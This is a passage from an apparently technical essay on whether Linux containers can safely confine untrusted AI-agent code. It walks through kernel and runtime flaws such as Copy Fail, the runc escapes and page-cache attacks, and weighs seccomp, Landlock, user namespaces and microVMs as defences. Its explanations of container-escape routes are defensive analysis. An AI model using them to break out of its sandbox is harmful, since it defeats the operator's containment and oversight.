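Default protections stopped the escape on many systems even before the fix. Aqua Security, a container security vendor, found that Docker's default seccomp filter and its AppArmor policy (a set of access rules) each blocked it, so a container was exposed only if both were disabled. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0492*, SELinux's default access policy on nodes of OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, also blocked it. Field Effect, another security company, considers the risk greatest where such protections are off or misconfigured, or where containers run with elevated privileges.

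The flaw affects unpatched kernels with version 1 enabled, and some were evidently still running years later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 2 June 2026, according to the vulnerability database GCVE, and gave federal agencies until 5 June to deal with it. The Dutch news report *VS meldt misbruik van vier jaar oud beveiligingslek in Linux-kernel* (Security.NL) notes that CISA published no details of the attacks, which may have taken place earlier. It is therefore unclear whether any affected systems had the default protections on.

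## How one kernel flaw breaks the isolation of every container

In CVE-2022-0492, the kernel omitted a single check, and under some conditions a contained process could then get a program of its choice to run as root on the host. Namespaces, cgroup limits, capabilities and system call filters all depend on checks in that same kernel. The case against using a shared kernel as a boundary for hostile code starts from this dependence:

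1. The kernel enforces every restriction on a container. Nothing else stands between a contained process and the host.
2. To decide whether to allow a request, the kernel reads records in its own memory. These hold the process's user ID and capabilities, its namespaces, its cgroup and its system call filter.
3. Anyone who can change those records is no longer bound by the restrictions they describe. An attacker can also get around the restrictions by changing something that the kernel shares between containers, such as a cached program that someone outside the container will run.

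In the earlier example, the container's root is user 100000 on the host, so the kernel stops its process from opening a file that only the host's root may read. Suppose an attacker uses a kernel flaw to change the kernel's record of that process, so that it shows the process as belonging to the host's root, with all of root's capabilities. The next time the process tries to open the file, the kernel performs the same check, but on the false record, and grants access.

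The kernel keeps its records of all containers in the same memory, so an attacker who can write freely to that memory can change any of them. This limits the benefit of adding restrictions. Namespaces, a seccomp filter and an SELinux policy can each keep an attacker away from the flawed code, but they all fail if the attacker gets past them and takes control of the kernel. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an analysis of the Copy Fail flaw, says that one vulnerable kernel widens the possible damage from one container to the whole machine.

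### Reach and control

A kernel flaw breaks a container's isolation only if an attacker can reach the flawed code from inside the container. Much of the kernel consists of drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have, and flaws in those drivers are normally harmless on that machine. Other code is unreachable because it runs only after a capability check that a contained process fails, or only through a system call that the process's filter blocks.

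Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed in April 2026, could not be reached on some machines that had the flawed code. The published exploit relied on a feature that passes file contents to the kernel's encryption code without copying them. The kernel developer Eric Biggers (2026) found that the exploit failed on the long-term 6.1 kernels because they had lost this feature the year before, seemingly by accident. Yet CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026), a copy of the kernel team's record, lists the 6.1 series as fixed only from version 6.1.170. Such a list shows operators whether a kernel contains flawed code, but not whether anyone can reach it.

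The flaw also has to give the attacker enough control to escape the container. Some flaws only let an attacker crash the host, which stops every container but doesn't let the attacker out. Others disclose parts of kernel memory, which can expose secrets or help with a second attack but doesn't remove the container's restrictions. Even limited control can be enough if the attacker can direct it. Copy Fail let an attacker change only four bytes at a time, but the attacker could choose both the bytes and the file.

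### Corrupted memory and broken rules

Kernel flaws can give an attacker this control in two ways. One is memory corruption. Most of the kernel is written in C, which doesn't check whether a write stays inside the memory meant for it. A mistake can make the kernel write past the end of a record, or keep using memory after assigning it to something else. If the damaged memory holds a process's credentials or a pointer to its namespaces, the attacker may be able to change what the process is allowed to do.

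Such attacks tend to be unreliable, since they depend on how the kernel has arranged its memory and often on precise timing. A failed attempt can crash the machine. On their website, copy.fail, the discoverers of Copy Fail put the success rate of a typical Linux privilege flaw at 30–80% per attempt, but they offer this as a rough comparison and cite no measurements.

The other way is a logic error. Each piece of code does what its author intended, but together they break a rule that the rest of the kernel relies on, such as that a process can't change a file it only has permission to read. The attacker can leave the credentials alone and change a shared object instead, which the kernel then uses as it normally would. The attack can work every time because the attacker doesn't need to guess how memory is arranged.

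Accounts of Copy Fail sometimes differ on how the attacker becomes root. In one passage, Microsoft writes that the attacker corrupts the kernel's record of credentials. The discoverers report that the attacker changes the cached copy of a program, which the kernel then runs as root under its normal rules. Microsoft's technical summary, earlier in the same article, matches the discoverers' account, so the passage about credentials is probably a mistake.

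The division isn't exact, because Copy Fail also involves a write past the end of an output area. But that write lands predictably in a cached file. The CVE record classifies the flaw as "incorrect resource transfer between spheres", meaning that a resource crossed from one domain of control into another when it shouldn't have.

### Copy Fail

Linux lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code through a special kind of socket. Until 2017, this interface read its input from one area of memory and wrote the result to another. A developer then optimised it by reusing the input's memory for the output. The input could include pages of the page cache, which the kernel passed by reference instead of copying, so pages that the program could only read ended up in an area where the kernel would write. One encryption method stored temporary data in that area and wrote four bytes past the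 end of its result, into the cached copy of a file.

The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) attributes the flaw to the interaction of several reasonable design changes made over many years. That would help explain why nobody noticed it for almost a decade. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected that this way of handing over cached pages might hide flaws. The firm's AI-based analysis tool, Xint Code, then examined the kernel's whole encryption subsystem in about an hour and found this flaw. The fix largely reverses the 2017 change and separates input from output again. The kernel developers note in its description that the optimisation had no benefit in this part of the code.

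On a machine without containers, the flaw lets any local user become root. Linux marks a few programs, such as the one for changing passwords, as setuid, so they run as their owner, usually root, no matter who starts them. If an attacker has altered the cached copy of a setuid program owned by root, the kernel runs the altered code as root. The discoverers demonstrated this with a 732-byte script that worked unchanged on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE.

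The flaw first appeared in Linux 4.14, according to the kernel team's record, which lists all earlier versions as unaffected. Rainbolt (2026), in a message to a security mailing list, quotes the team's text, which also names the change that introduced the flaw. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) gives the first affected version as 4.17 and dates it to 2017, but 4.17 came out in June 2018, whereas 4.14 came out in November 2017. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, lists Ubuntu's 4.15 kernels as affected and its 4.4 kernels as unaffected, so the flaw can't have begun in 4.17.

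Before installing the fix, an operator could make the flawed code unreachable. If the code was a loadable module, blocking that module was enough. Rainbolt passes on a warning that this doesn't work on some common enterprise kernels, which have the code built in. For those, CERT/CC gives a startup setting that requires a reboot. For containers, CERT/CC also suggests a seccomp filter or an AppArmor rule that refuses this kind of socket. Blocking the interface could break other software. Rainbolt found code that uses it in Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and disk encryption programs, though none of them failed in his limited tests.

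Kernel developers have since begun to restrict the interface. In a message on a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2026), Biggers reports that the interface's maintainer has accepted a patch marking it as deprecated. He has also proposed removing the no-copy feature everywhere, which he says would have prevented Copy Fail.

### Changed in memory, unchanged on disk

An attack can change a program without changing its file on disk because of how the kernel reads files. *Page Cache*, part of the kernel's documentation, explains that normal reads, writes and memory maps (which make a file appear as part of a program's memory) all go through the page cache, where the kernel keeps file data in memory. The kernel also uses this cache when it starts a program. *A security bug in AEAD sockets*, a 2026 report from the Linux news site LWN, stresses that the pages exposed to Copy Fail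 are the same physical pages that serve every read and execution of the file. Once four bytes in such a page have changed, everyone who reads the file gets the altered version, unless their program specifically requests a direct read from the disk, which returns the original.

After an ordinary write, the kernel marks the cached page as dirty, meaning it is newer than the copy on disk. *Writing Dirty Pages to Disk*, from an O'Reilly textbook on the kernel, describes how the kernel uses these marks to find the pages it should write back later. Copy Fail's change bypasses the ordinary write path, so the kernel doesn't mark the page as dirty and has no reason to write it to disk. If the kernel needs the memory for something else, it discards the page, and the next process to read that part of the file gets the unmodified copy from disk.

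Pages remain in the cache indefinitely if there is enough free memory, according to O'Reilly's *The Page Cache*. The alteration can therefore last for seconds or for as long as the machine stays on. A reboot always removes it.

This makes an attack hard to investigate. According to the discoverers, file integrity checkers normally read through the page cache, so they can detect the change while the altered page is there. Once that page is gone, the file matches its expected checksum again, and a copy of the disk shows no sign of the attack. A weekly scan would probably miss it. CERT/CC and the University of Toronto warn more broadly that file integrity checks don't catch the change. The kernel can also verify each program as it starts, and the strictest setting of this feature catches the altered version before it runs.

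### From one container to the next

Containers that run from the same image use the same read-only layers, and Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* notes that the containers share one page cache entry for each file they read from those layers. This saves a lot of memory when a machine runs a hundred agent sessions from one image.

Sharing is normally safe because the first ordinary write to a file triggers what Docker calls a copy-up. The kernel copies the whole file into the container's own writable layer and changes only the copy. Copy Fail's change doesn't count as a write, so it triggers no copy-up and alters the shared page itself. Suppose containers A and B run from the same image, C runs from an image with no layers in common, and code in A changes a file from its image.

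| Who reads the file | After an ordinary write in A | After a Copy Fail change in A |
|---|---|---|
| Container A | New content | Altered content |
| Container B | Original | Altered content |
| Container C, with its own file of the same name | Original | Original |
| A host program that reads the file in the image layer | Original | Altered content |
| Container A after a reboot | New content, if the operator kept A's writable layer | Original |

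Namespaces don't prevent this, because they control which files a process can find, and the attacker changes only a file that the container is supposed to see. Resource limits don't stop it either, since changing four bytes uses almost no resources.

An attacker who becomes root in A is still in A's namespaces and subject to A's other restrictions. To gain control of the host, they need a more privileged program outside A to read or run the altered file. That program could be in a container that has administrative powers over the host and is built on the same layers, or it could be a host program that runs files from a directory shared with A. Whether such a program exists depends on how the operator has set up the machine.

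This may be why early warnings were cautious. Stanescu wrote on 30 April that the flaw "may facilitate" container escape and that no exploit for it was public yet. CSA Singapore's government alert, *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel*, uses similar language. The discoverers were more confident, calling the flaw a means of container escape and announcing a second article about Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on groups of machines. Even without control of the host, an attacker can do serious harm. If B belongs to another customer, the attacker can run code among that customer's files and credentials.

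Virtual machines limit the spread because each guest kernel has its own page cache. CERT/CC points out that the guest kernel can have the same flaw, but that an attacker can't use it directly to reach the host.

### Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe

Two earlier flaws also let ordinary users change the cached contents of files they only had permission to read. Dirty COW, from 2016, was named after copy-on-write, the rule that the kernel makes a private copy of a shared page before a process changes it. If two operations on the same page interfered with each other, the process could write to the shared original instead. An attacker had to get the timing right, which could take many attempts and occasionally crashed the system. The fix made the kernel track whether it had made the copy.

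Dirty Pipe, a 2022 flaw, was in the kernel's code for pipes, which carry data from one program to another. The kernel failed to reset a marker on a reused pipe buffer, so data sent through the pipe could overwrite a cached page. Developers fixed the flaw by clearing the marker. Exploiting it didn't depend on timing, but it existed only in kernels from version 5.8 onwards. Copy Fail could be exploited just as reliably and affected kernels from a much longer period.

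The three mistakes were in the code for memory management, pipes and encryption, so fixing one did not prevent the next. Cached files are safe only if every part of the kernel that receives a reference to a cached page treats the page as read-only. Kernel developers often pass references because copying is slow, so the same kind of error could occur in many places.

Two more flaws became public on 7 May, within days of Copy Fail's disclosure. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) places one in the code for IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic, and the other in a protocol that a distributed filesystem uses. Much as with Copy Fail, the kernel encrypted or decrypted data in place, in memory that it shared with something else, and a local attacker could corrupt the cached contents of readable files, according to Red Hat's description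 in GCVE's *RHSA-2026:21695* (2026).

### User namespaces help and hurt

User namespaces reduce the damage from some attacks, because the container's root user is an ordinary user on the host. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) tested this by running the public Copy Fail exploit in a rootless container, which is started by an ordinary user and has its own user namespace. The setup matched the one GNOME, a desktop software project, uses for its automated builds. The kernel blocked the exploit's attempt to become root.

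That is good evidence that the published script fails, but weaker evidence that the flaw can't be exploited. Changing the cached page requires only permission to read the file, and a user namespace doesn't remove that permission. A container that shared the file would presumably still have received the altered version.

User namespaces let attackers reach kernel code that only administrators could run before Linux 3.8. An ordinary user can create a user namespace and a network namespace together, then configure the new network. This doesn't change the host's network, but the host's kernel runs the same code that it runs for an administrator, so that user can exploit a bug in the code without being root.

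Ubuntu's security team has recorded this problem for several flaws. In its priority notes for two from 2023 (OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2023-42756* and *UBUNTU-CVE-2023-42753*), the team writes that an attacker can exploit them "by using unprivileged user namespaces".

Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), which became public on 13 May 2026, appears to be a more recent example. It was a logic flaw in the same IPsec modules as one of the Dirty Frag flaws. Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) warns that a local user could become root and that code in a container might be able to escape, though no exploit for escape was public. The bulletin's summary lists all Ubuntu releases as affected, but its version table lists 14.04, 16.04 and 18.04 as unaffected. The same kernel update fixes Fragnesia and Dirty Frag. Operators who couldn't install it could block the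 modules, but any VPN that depended on them would stop working.

LinuxTeck's *Fragnesia*, an article on a trade site, reports that Ubuntu systems are partly protected against the public exploit if they stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. This makes sense because setting up IPsec normally requires the capability to administer a network, which an ordinary user gets through a user namespace. The article recommends patching anyway. Ubuntu's bulletin doesn't mention user namespaces.

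An operator can get most of the benefit of user namespaces without most of the risk, which depends on who creates the namespace and which capabilities the code keeps inside it. A runtime can give a container its own user namespace, drop the capabilities the workload doesn't need, and then stop code in the container from creating more user namespaces. Root in the container then has little power on the host and can't reach much of the extra kernel code that user namespaces expose.

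Turning off unprivileged user namespaces is harder on a developer's computer, because Bubblewrap, which Codex and Zed use to confine their agents' commands, normally relies on them. If an administrator turns them off for everyone, the agent's sandbox may stop working. The administrator can make an exception for trusted tools, but then has to make sure that the confined commands can't use it too.

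### Escapes that need no kernel flaw

A bug in the container runtime can let a container escape even when the kernel enforces every rule correctly, because the runtime has high privileges on the host and has to handle files and processes that the container controls.

CVE-2019-5736 was a flaw of this kind in runc. A hostile container could overwrite the runc program on the host, and the attacker's code would then run as the host's root. The attack could happen when someone started a container from a hostile image or ran a new command in a container the attacker already controlled. An agent harness that keeps one container open runs a new command in it every time the model chooses one, whereas in 2019 this might have happened only when an administrator occasionally logged in to look at something. The maintainers fixed the flaw by making runc work from a protected copy of itself. A user namespace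 that didn't map the host's root also blocked the attack, because the container's root then couldn't write to the runc file.

The leaked host directory in CVE-2024-21626 was also caused by a flaw in runc, not the kernel. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Red Hat OpenShift Container Platform 4.12* (2026) describes CVE-2025-31133, a flaw in how the runtime hides sensitive kernel files from a container by covering them with something harmless. The runtime followed a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, without checking that it led to the right place, so a local user could gain privileges. A patch is available for this flaw too. Operators can often patch a runtime without rebooting the machine, while a kernel update usually requires a reboot.

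Code can escape a misconfigured container without exploiting a software flaw. Docker's privileged mode, meant for special tasks such as managing hardware, gives a container all capabilities and access to the host's devices, and removes the seccomp filter and AppArmor policy. Without a user namespace, root in such a container has about as much power as root on the host, so code can escape using the permissions it already has.

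Mounting Docker's control socket in a container has much the same effect. The Docker service normally runs as root on the host, and it starts whatever containers its clients request, including ones with full access to the host's files. A contained process that can send commands to the service therefore controls the host, even if its own container has no capabilities. Operators have a reason to mount the socket for coding agents, since many software projects build and test container images. Kernel and runtime updates don't remove the exposure, but operators can avoid it by giving the agent a build service that doesn't accept arbitrary Docker commands, or a separate Docker service inside a virtual machine.

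## The case that a hardened container is a sufficient boundary

Operators choose whether to use privileged mode or mount a control socket, and people who defend containers think most other weaknesses in a container are also the operator's choice. *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)* (Gravi, 2026) says that people who call containers "not a security boundary" usually mean only that a container isn't a virtual machine. That is correct, but their listeners tend to conclude that securing a container is pointless, which doesn't follow. Tianon Gravi, a Debian developer who has worked with containers for more than thirteen years, claims that Docker's defaults don't strongly isolate parties who distrust each other, but that a hardened configuration does. A virtual machine comes with a hypervisor, whereas a container's operator has to assemble the boundary from parts that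 Linux already has.

Gravi accepts that a kernel exploit can cross a container's boundary where it wouldn't cross a virtual machine's. As evidence he lists CVE-2019-5736, CVE-2022-0492 and CVE-2024-21626, and says all three happened in "correctly configured" production containers. He may be conceding too much, because two of these were flaws in runc rather than the kernel, and Aqua Security says that Docker's default seccomp filter and AppArmor policy each blocked the third, a cgroup flaw.

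### The parts and what each one removes

Before the kernel carries out a system call, seccomp runs a small filter program that the runtime attached to the process. Depending on the result, the call goes ahead, fails with an error, or waits for a supervising program to decide. Child processes inherit the filter, and a process can't remove it.

Docker describes its default filter as "moderately protective" and says in its documentation that it refuses around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The filter is a list of permitted calls, so it also refuses new kernel calls until someone adds them to the list. Many of the refused calls affect things that have no namespace, such as the clock and the kernel's store of keys. Others load kernel modules or trace programs. Docker refuses io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers.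 Most of these calls would also fail because the container lacks the required capability. Creating a user namespace is an exception because it needs no capability, so the filter alone blocks it and keeps a good deal of kernel code out of reach.

Docker gives a container's root user a reduced set of capabilities, which still includes the one for building raw network packets. The ping command used to need that capability, but Gravi points out that the kernel has offered an alternative for more than a decade. He drops every capability and would add back only those the workload needs.

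A Linux Security Module checks access later than seccomp does, when the kernel is about to act on a file, socket or other object. AppArmor's rules mostly name file paths, while SELinux labels every process and object and has rules about which labels may interact. An administrator sets up both, but an ordinary program can apply Landlock to itself and its future children, which suits tools that run on a developer's own computer.

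Gravi recommends three more settings, including the no-new-privileges flag, which stops a process from gaining privileges by running a setuid program. The published Copy Fail exploit gained root access by running an altered setuid program, so the flag should have blocked that last step inside the container. The flag wouldn't have protected the cached file, which another container might still run.

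He also runs the workload as an ordinary user, which he considers arguably better in one respect than a user namespace. With a user namespace, the container's root is harmless on the host but can still read secrets and change programs inside the container, which an ordinary user can't do. The remaining setting, a read-only root filesystem, prevents an intruder from installing tools or replacing programs by normal means. It would not have stopped Copy Fail, which needed only read permission.

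| Part | Docker's default | Gravi's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | On | On, with the same filter |
| AppArmor policy | On, if the host supports AppArmor | The same |
| Sensitive files under /proc | Several hidden | The same |
| Capabilities | A reduced set | None |
| No-new-privileges | Off | On |
| User | Root, unless the image names another | An ordinary user |
| Root filesystem | Writable | Read-only, with temporary space in memory |
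| Own user namespace | Off | Off |

Gravi's example sets no resource limits and leaves the network open, so an agent's operator would have to set limits and restrict network access. A coding agent that installs system packages would also need some of the example's settings relaxed.

### Overlapping layers

Jessie Frazelle, who added Docker's default seccomp filter and maintained its AppArmor policy, argues in *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* that the layers are valuable because some of them overlap. If code in a default container tries to mount a filesystem, the seccomp filter, the AppArmor policy and a missing capability each block it. If one of them has a gap or an operator switches it off, the other two still block the mount. The overlap protects against mistakes in a policy, but it doesn't help once an attacker controls the kernel.

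The makers of gVisor had written that it can be extremely difficult to define a reliable policy for programs nobody has seen before. Frazelle replied that she had done it. By her account, she tested the default filter with every Dockerfile (the recipe for an image) on GitHub and logged each system call that failed. This is good evidence that the filter rarely breaks ordinary software. It is weaker evidence that the filter stops attackers, since a filter loose enough for all those images leaves more than 250 system calls open.

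She also ran a public contest for years to escape from a container behind her filter, and as far as Gravi knows, nobody ever won. This is some evidence that the container was secure, but someone with an unpublished kernel exploit would have had more profitable uses for it. Frazelle doesn't claim that containers are as secure as virtual machines. She thinks gVisor can't be more secure than Docker's defaults and is surely less secure than a real hypervisor, and adds that "literally nothing is secure".

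### Bottomley's measure

James Bottomley, a kernel developer who worked at IBM, complained that both sides of this debate were arguing from impressions. He proposed a number, the horizontal attack profile, which estimates how many bugs in the host's kernel a workload could run into. It can be written as

*H* = Σ *d*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ

where the sum covers every host kernel function that runs, *L*ᵢ is the length of the function in lines and *d*ᵢ is its number of bugs per line. Bottomley, in *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, assumes that *d* is the same throughout the kernel, so only the amount of code matters. He used the kernel's own tracing tool to record which functions ran once a program had settled into steady operation.

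Bottomley's team compared Docker with Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine. The workloads were a Redis database and web servers in Node.js and Python. *Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018), which covers Bottomley's talk that year, reports that Docker did 10–30% worse than Kata, a far smaller difference than advocates of hypervisors had suggested. Bottomley concluded that a container with a well-made seccomp filter carries about the same risk as a virtual machine, to within a few tens of percent, though he called writing such a filter "horrible".

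The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it records what well-behaved programs do. Bottomley acknowledges that malicious code could run far more of the kernel, but he argued that the filter would refuse every call the program doesn't normally make. In the comments under his post, Robert O'Callahan objected that a permitted call can still run very different kernel code depending on what it is applied to. For example, a filter can allow or refuse calls to open files, but it can't check which file is being opened. Bottomley replied that it could, and O'Callahan, who leads a debugging project that relies on seccomp, explained why this was wrong. The same limitation later caused trouble for Docker.

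Another commenter, Yiwen Li, questioned the assumption that *d* is uniform. His group had found fewer bugs in the parts of the kernel that programs use most. If that pattern holds, Bottomley's workloads ran mainly through the safest code, while an attacker would look for ways into the less-used parts.

Bottomley had an interest in the result, because IBM was developing Nabla, a container system that scored best on his measure. He was open about having wanted that headline. His project also found a weakness in Kata, which uses virtual machines. After the traces showed Kata using the host's kernel in an odd way, an intern managed to crash a host from inside a Kata container. The fault was in the file-sharing interface, and Bottomley didn't consider it serious, but it shows that a virtual machine can be carelessly connected to its host.

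*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) refined the measure by replacing the uniform *d* with a score for how likely attackers are to exploit each function. Firecracker, a hypervisor for microVMs, called into the host's kernel more than any other platform tested, and ordinary containers ranked near the bottom. This result alone doesn't show that containers are safer than Firecracker, because, as the paper warns, the measure misses layered defences. Hostile code in a microVM has to take control of Firecracker before it can freely choose which calls reach the host's kernel.

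*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code by counting how many different system calls reached the host under a light and a heavy workload. Firecracker made 13 under both, gVisor made 33 and 41, and an ordinary container made 57 and 62. The container ranks last, though this count is cruder than the one from 2021.

They also checked which of fourteen risky kernel interfaces the code inside could reach. The container and one of the microVM products each exposed eleven, and another microVM product exposed twelve, although in a microVM the guest's kernel normally handles these requests. The product built on Firecracker exposed seven and gVisor five. The container in these tests ran without any seccomp filter, so it wasn't hardened in Gravi's sense and was less restricted than Docker's defaults. Docker's default filter blocks at least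 four of the fourteen interfaces. Only three were out of reach in the test, so the filter would have lowered the container's count by at least one.

### One patch for every container

A shared kernel also makes a known kernel flaw easier to fix. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, points out in *Linux Container Security* (2014) that an operator can fix every container on a host by upgrading the host's kernel and restarting them. With virtual machines, somebody has to update the kernel in every image, which takes longer, and they may put it off because of the disruption. Bottomley, quoted in LWN's *Bottomley: Containers and Cloud Security*, estimates that the kernel accounts for about half of all vulnerabilities, and says containers move responsibility for that half from the customer to the cloud provider.

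Garrett wasn't persuaded that this made containers safer. An attacker generally needs to be running code in the container already to use a kernel flaw, and by then can reach nearly everything the container holds. With agents, the operator expects hostile code in the container and mainly wants to keep it there, so a single host patch matters more than Garrett allowed. But until the operator patches the host, every container on it is exposed, whereas an unpatched guest kernel exposes only its own virtual machine.

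Garrett thought that containers didn't need to be as secure as hypervisors, only close enough that the difference didn't matter. In 2014 he judged that they weren't there yet, because automated tests that made random system calls kept finding kernel bugs. He admitted in a footnote that the last time he ran such a test in Docker inside a virtual machine, it crashed the host.

### Docker's response to Copy Fail

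Copy Fail tested this view in practice. The attack needed a socket connected to the kernel's encryption code, and Docker's default settings let any container create one. Gravi's extra settings would not have prevented this, because creating the socket requires no capability or root access.

Docker (2026) gives a frank account of its response. Docker Engine 29.4.2 changed the default seccomp filter to refuse encryption sockets. A program normally creates a socket by passing the kind of socket as a plain number, which the filter can compare with a list. But some 32-bit programs use an older system call, socketcall, which covers many network operations. The program puts the details in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, the address where they begin.

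A seccomp filter can check only the values that a program passes directly. It can't follow pointers, so it can't distinguish a request for an encryption socket from a request for an ordinary network connection. File names are also passed by pointer, so a filter can't check them either. Letting filters follow pointers wouldn't solve the problem because, as O'Callahan told Bottomley, another thread of the same program could change the memory after the filter checked it and before the kernel read it.

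Docker therefore blocked socketcall completely, assuming that only old programs still used it. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including software built with Go and tools for running games. Restricting the block to 32-bit containers wouldn't have been enough, because 64-bit programs can make the old call too.

Docker version 29.4.3 restored socketcall and moved the main block to AppArmor and SELinux. The kernel calls these modules when it creates a socket, whichever system call made the request, and they can check what kind of socket it is. Docker kept the seccomp rule as a second layer for requests made through the usual socket system call.

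Whether the new block works depends on the host. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine, notes that the SELinux rule works only if the operator has turned on a setting that is off by default. On a host without either module, socketcall remains open, as Docker concludes, although its account begins by saying that anyone with version 29.4.3 is not exposed. Docker's documentation of the filter still lists socketcall as blocked, which was true only of 29.4.2.

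Docker had met this obstacle before. Its default filter once permitted only five kinds of socket, including local and internet sockets but not encryption sockets. Docker withdrew the rule because, as Cormack explains in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, a program could get around it with socketcall. If Docker had kept the rule and also enforced it through AppArmor and SELinux, its containers on hosts running those modules would have been protected against Copy Fail before anyone discovered the flaw.

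Docker has since moved back in that direction. According to its release notes, version 29.8.0 in September 2026 used AppArmor and SELinux to stop containers from using socketcall to open another kind of socket, which they could use to communicate with virtual machines on the host. Version 29.10.0, dated 16 November, uses both AppArmor and seccomp to block obsolete kinds of socket.

Docker concludes that the container runtime is often the quickest place to add protection, because one update covers every container on the host without a reboot. It says that for several days the engine was the only place where users could add protection without rebuilding a kernel. This is slightly overstated, because many users could also block the kernel module, as Docker itself advises. Docker changed its defaults only after the flaw was public, so anyone who had known about it earlier could have exploited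 it in a default container for years.

### A sandbox designed for agent code

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for the many short commands that an agent runs on a developer's computer, and it needs no root access or container image. It makes each decision as early as it safely can. The files a command may use and the network ports it may connect to are often known in advance, so Sandlock turns them into Landlock rules before the command starts. A seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. The supervisor that counts memory and processes also handles decisions that seccomp can't make alone, which depend on what the program does while running.

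This avoids the problem with pointers for network connections. When a program asks to connect to an address, the kernel holds the call while the supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory. The supervisor checks its copy and, if the policy allows the address, uses that copy to make the connection itself. If the program changes its memory in the meantime, the change has no effect, because the kernel never goes back to read it.

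Sandlock can also collect a command's file changes separately, so the user can inspect them before accepting or discarding them. It can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access and pass its output to another that can use the network but can't open the original files. The second stage can still leak whatever it receives, so the split helps only if the developer chooses it well.

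On a small Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. A Redis database ran as fast under Sandlock as without a sandbox, but reached only about 76% of that speed under Docker. Connections that pass through Sandlock's supervisor are slower, with a round trip of 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the difference is negligible for an agent that waits a second or more for its model. Python, Node.js, make and pytest all worked once Wang and Zheng had given them access to their temporary directories.

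Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or connect to a forbidden address, and Sandlock gave the intended result each time. This shows that Sandlock enforces its policies in straightforward cases. None of the checks attacked the kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine. Gravi goes further than they do, since he thinks a hardened container can separate parties who distrust each other.

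*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for macOS, notes that many agent sandboxes on the market rely on a shared kernel. It considers containers weaker than microVMs, but finds the comparison less clear for sandboxes that enforce a detailed policy in the kernel, because it depends on the threat model. On a developer's laptop, the most likely harm may be a deleted directory or a stolen key, and Sandlock's file and network rules address both.

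### What survives an escape

NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for the same two kernel features. Its OpenShell product runs agents in Docker containers with Landlock rules and a seccomp filter, and also applies a policy to their outgoing requests. NVIDIA says in *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) that container escape techniques can't bypass Landlock and seccomp, and that the rules still apply to an agent that gets out of its namespaces.

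A hardened container is a sufficient boundary against some escapes. If a runtime leaks a host directory into the container, as runc once did, Landlock rules still apply to the contained process and should block its access to files the rules don't allow.

Other escapes use a process that the agent didn't start. In the 2019 runc flaw, the attacker's code ran as the host's root in such a process, and Landlock rules apply only to the process that adopted them and its descendants. An altered program in the page cache poses the same problem if a host service runs it. An attacker who gains control of the kernel can also change the Landlock rules and the filter in memory. According to NVIDIA's own page, the host's kernel enforces both. The contrast in the page's title is also misleading, since the kernel enforces namespaces too, and Docker containers have a seccomp filter by default.

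### Flaws that the code can't reach

Defenders of containers can accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter for a flaw the attacker can't reach. A filter that blocks the only way to the flawed code prevents the attack, even though an attacker who controlled the kernel could remove the filter. The cgroup flaw from 2022 is an example. Fragnesia is probably another, at least for its public exploit, because Docker's default filter prevents a container from creating the user namespace that the attack's setup seems to require.

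Tighter system call filters put more kernel flaws out of reach. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, describes Confine, a tool that analyses the programs in an image to determine which system calls they could make. Across 150 Docker images, it disabled at least 145 calls, about three times as many as Docker's default, and neutralised 51 known kernel flaws. A later tool, which also analyses the programs as they run, produced filters about 20% smaller and blocked 36% more of the calls linked to known flaws. Another project scored how far containers expose system calls that appear in real exploit code. Secure runtimes did 4.2 to 7.5 times better than default ones.

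These figures describe flaws that researchers already knew about. They still give some reason to expect protection against new flaws, because a filter built from a program's needs isn't designed around any particular flaw. Such a filter would have blocked encryption sockets for almost any program that doesn't use them, provided an LSM rule also covered socketcall. But building the filter requires knowing in advance which programs will run, and an agent's operator usually doesn't know that.

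It is harder to block access to flaws in commonly used kernel code. A filter can block some of the less common system calls related to the code that contained Dirty Pipe and Dirty COW, but it can't block the use of pipes or memory by a program that has to compile software and run tests.

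## The case that untrusted agent code needs its own kernel

People who want a separate kernel for agent code accept that no filter can block everything an attacker might use, so they run each sandbox on its own kernel rather than the host's. That kernel provides the pipes, files and memory the agent's programs need. An attacker who exploits a flaw in it controls the sandbox but still has to find a way to the host.

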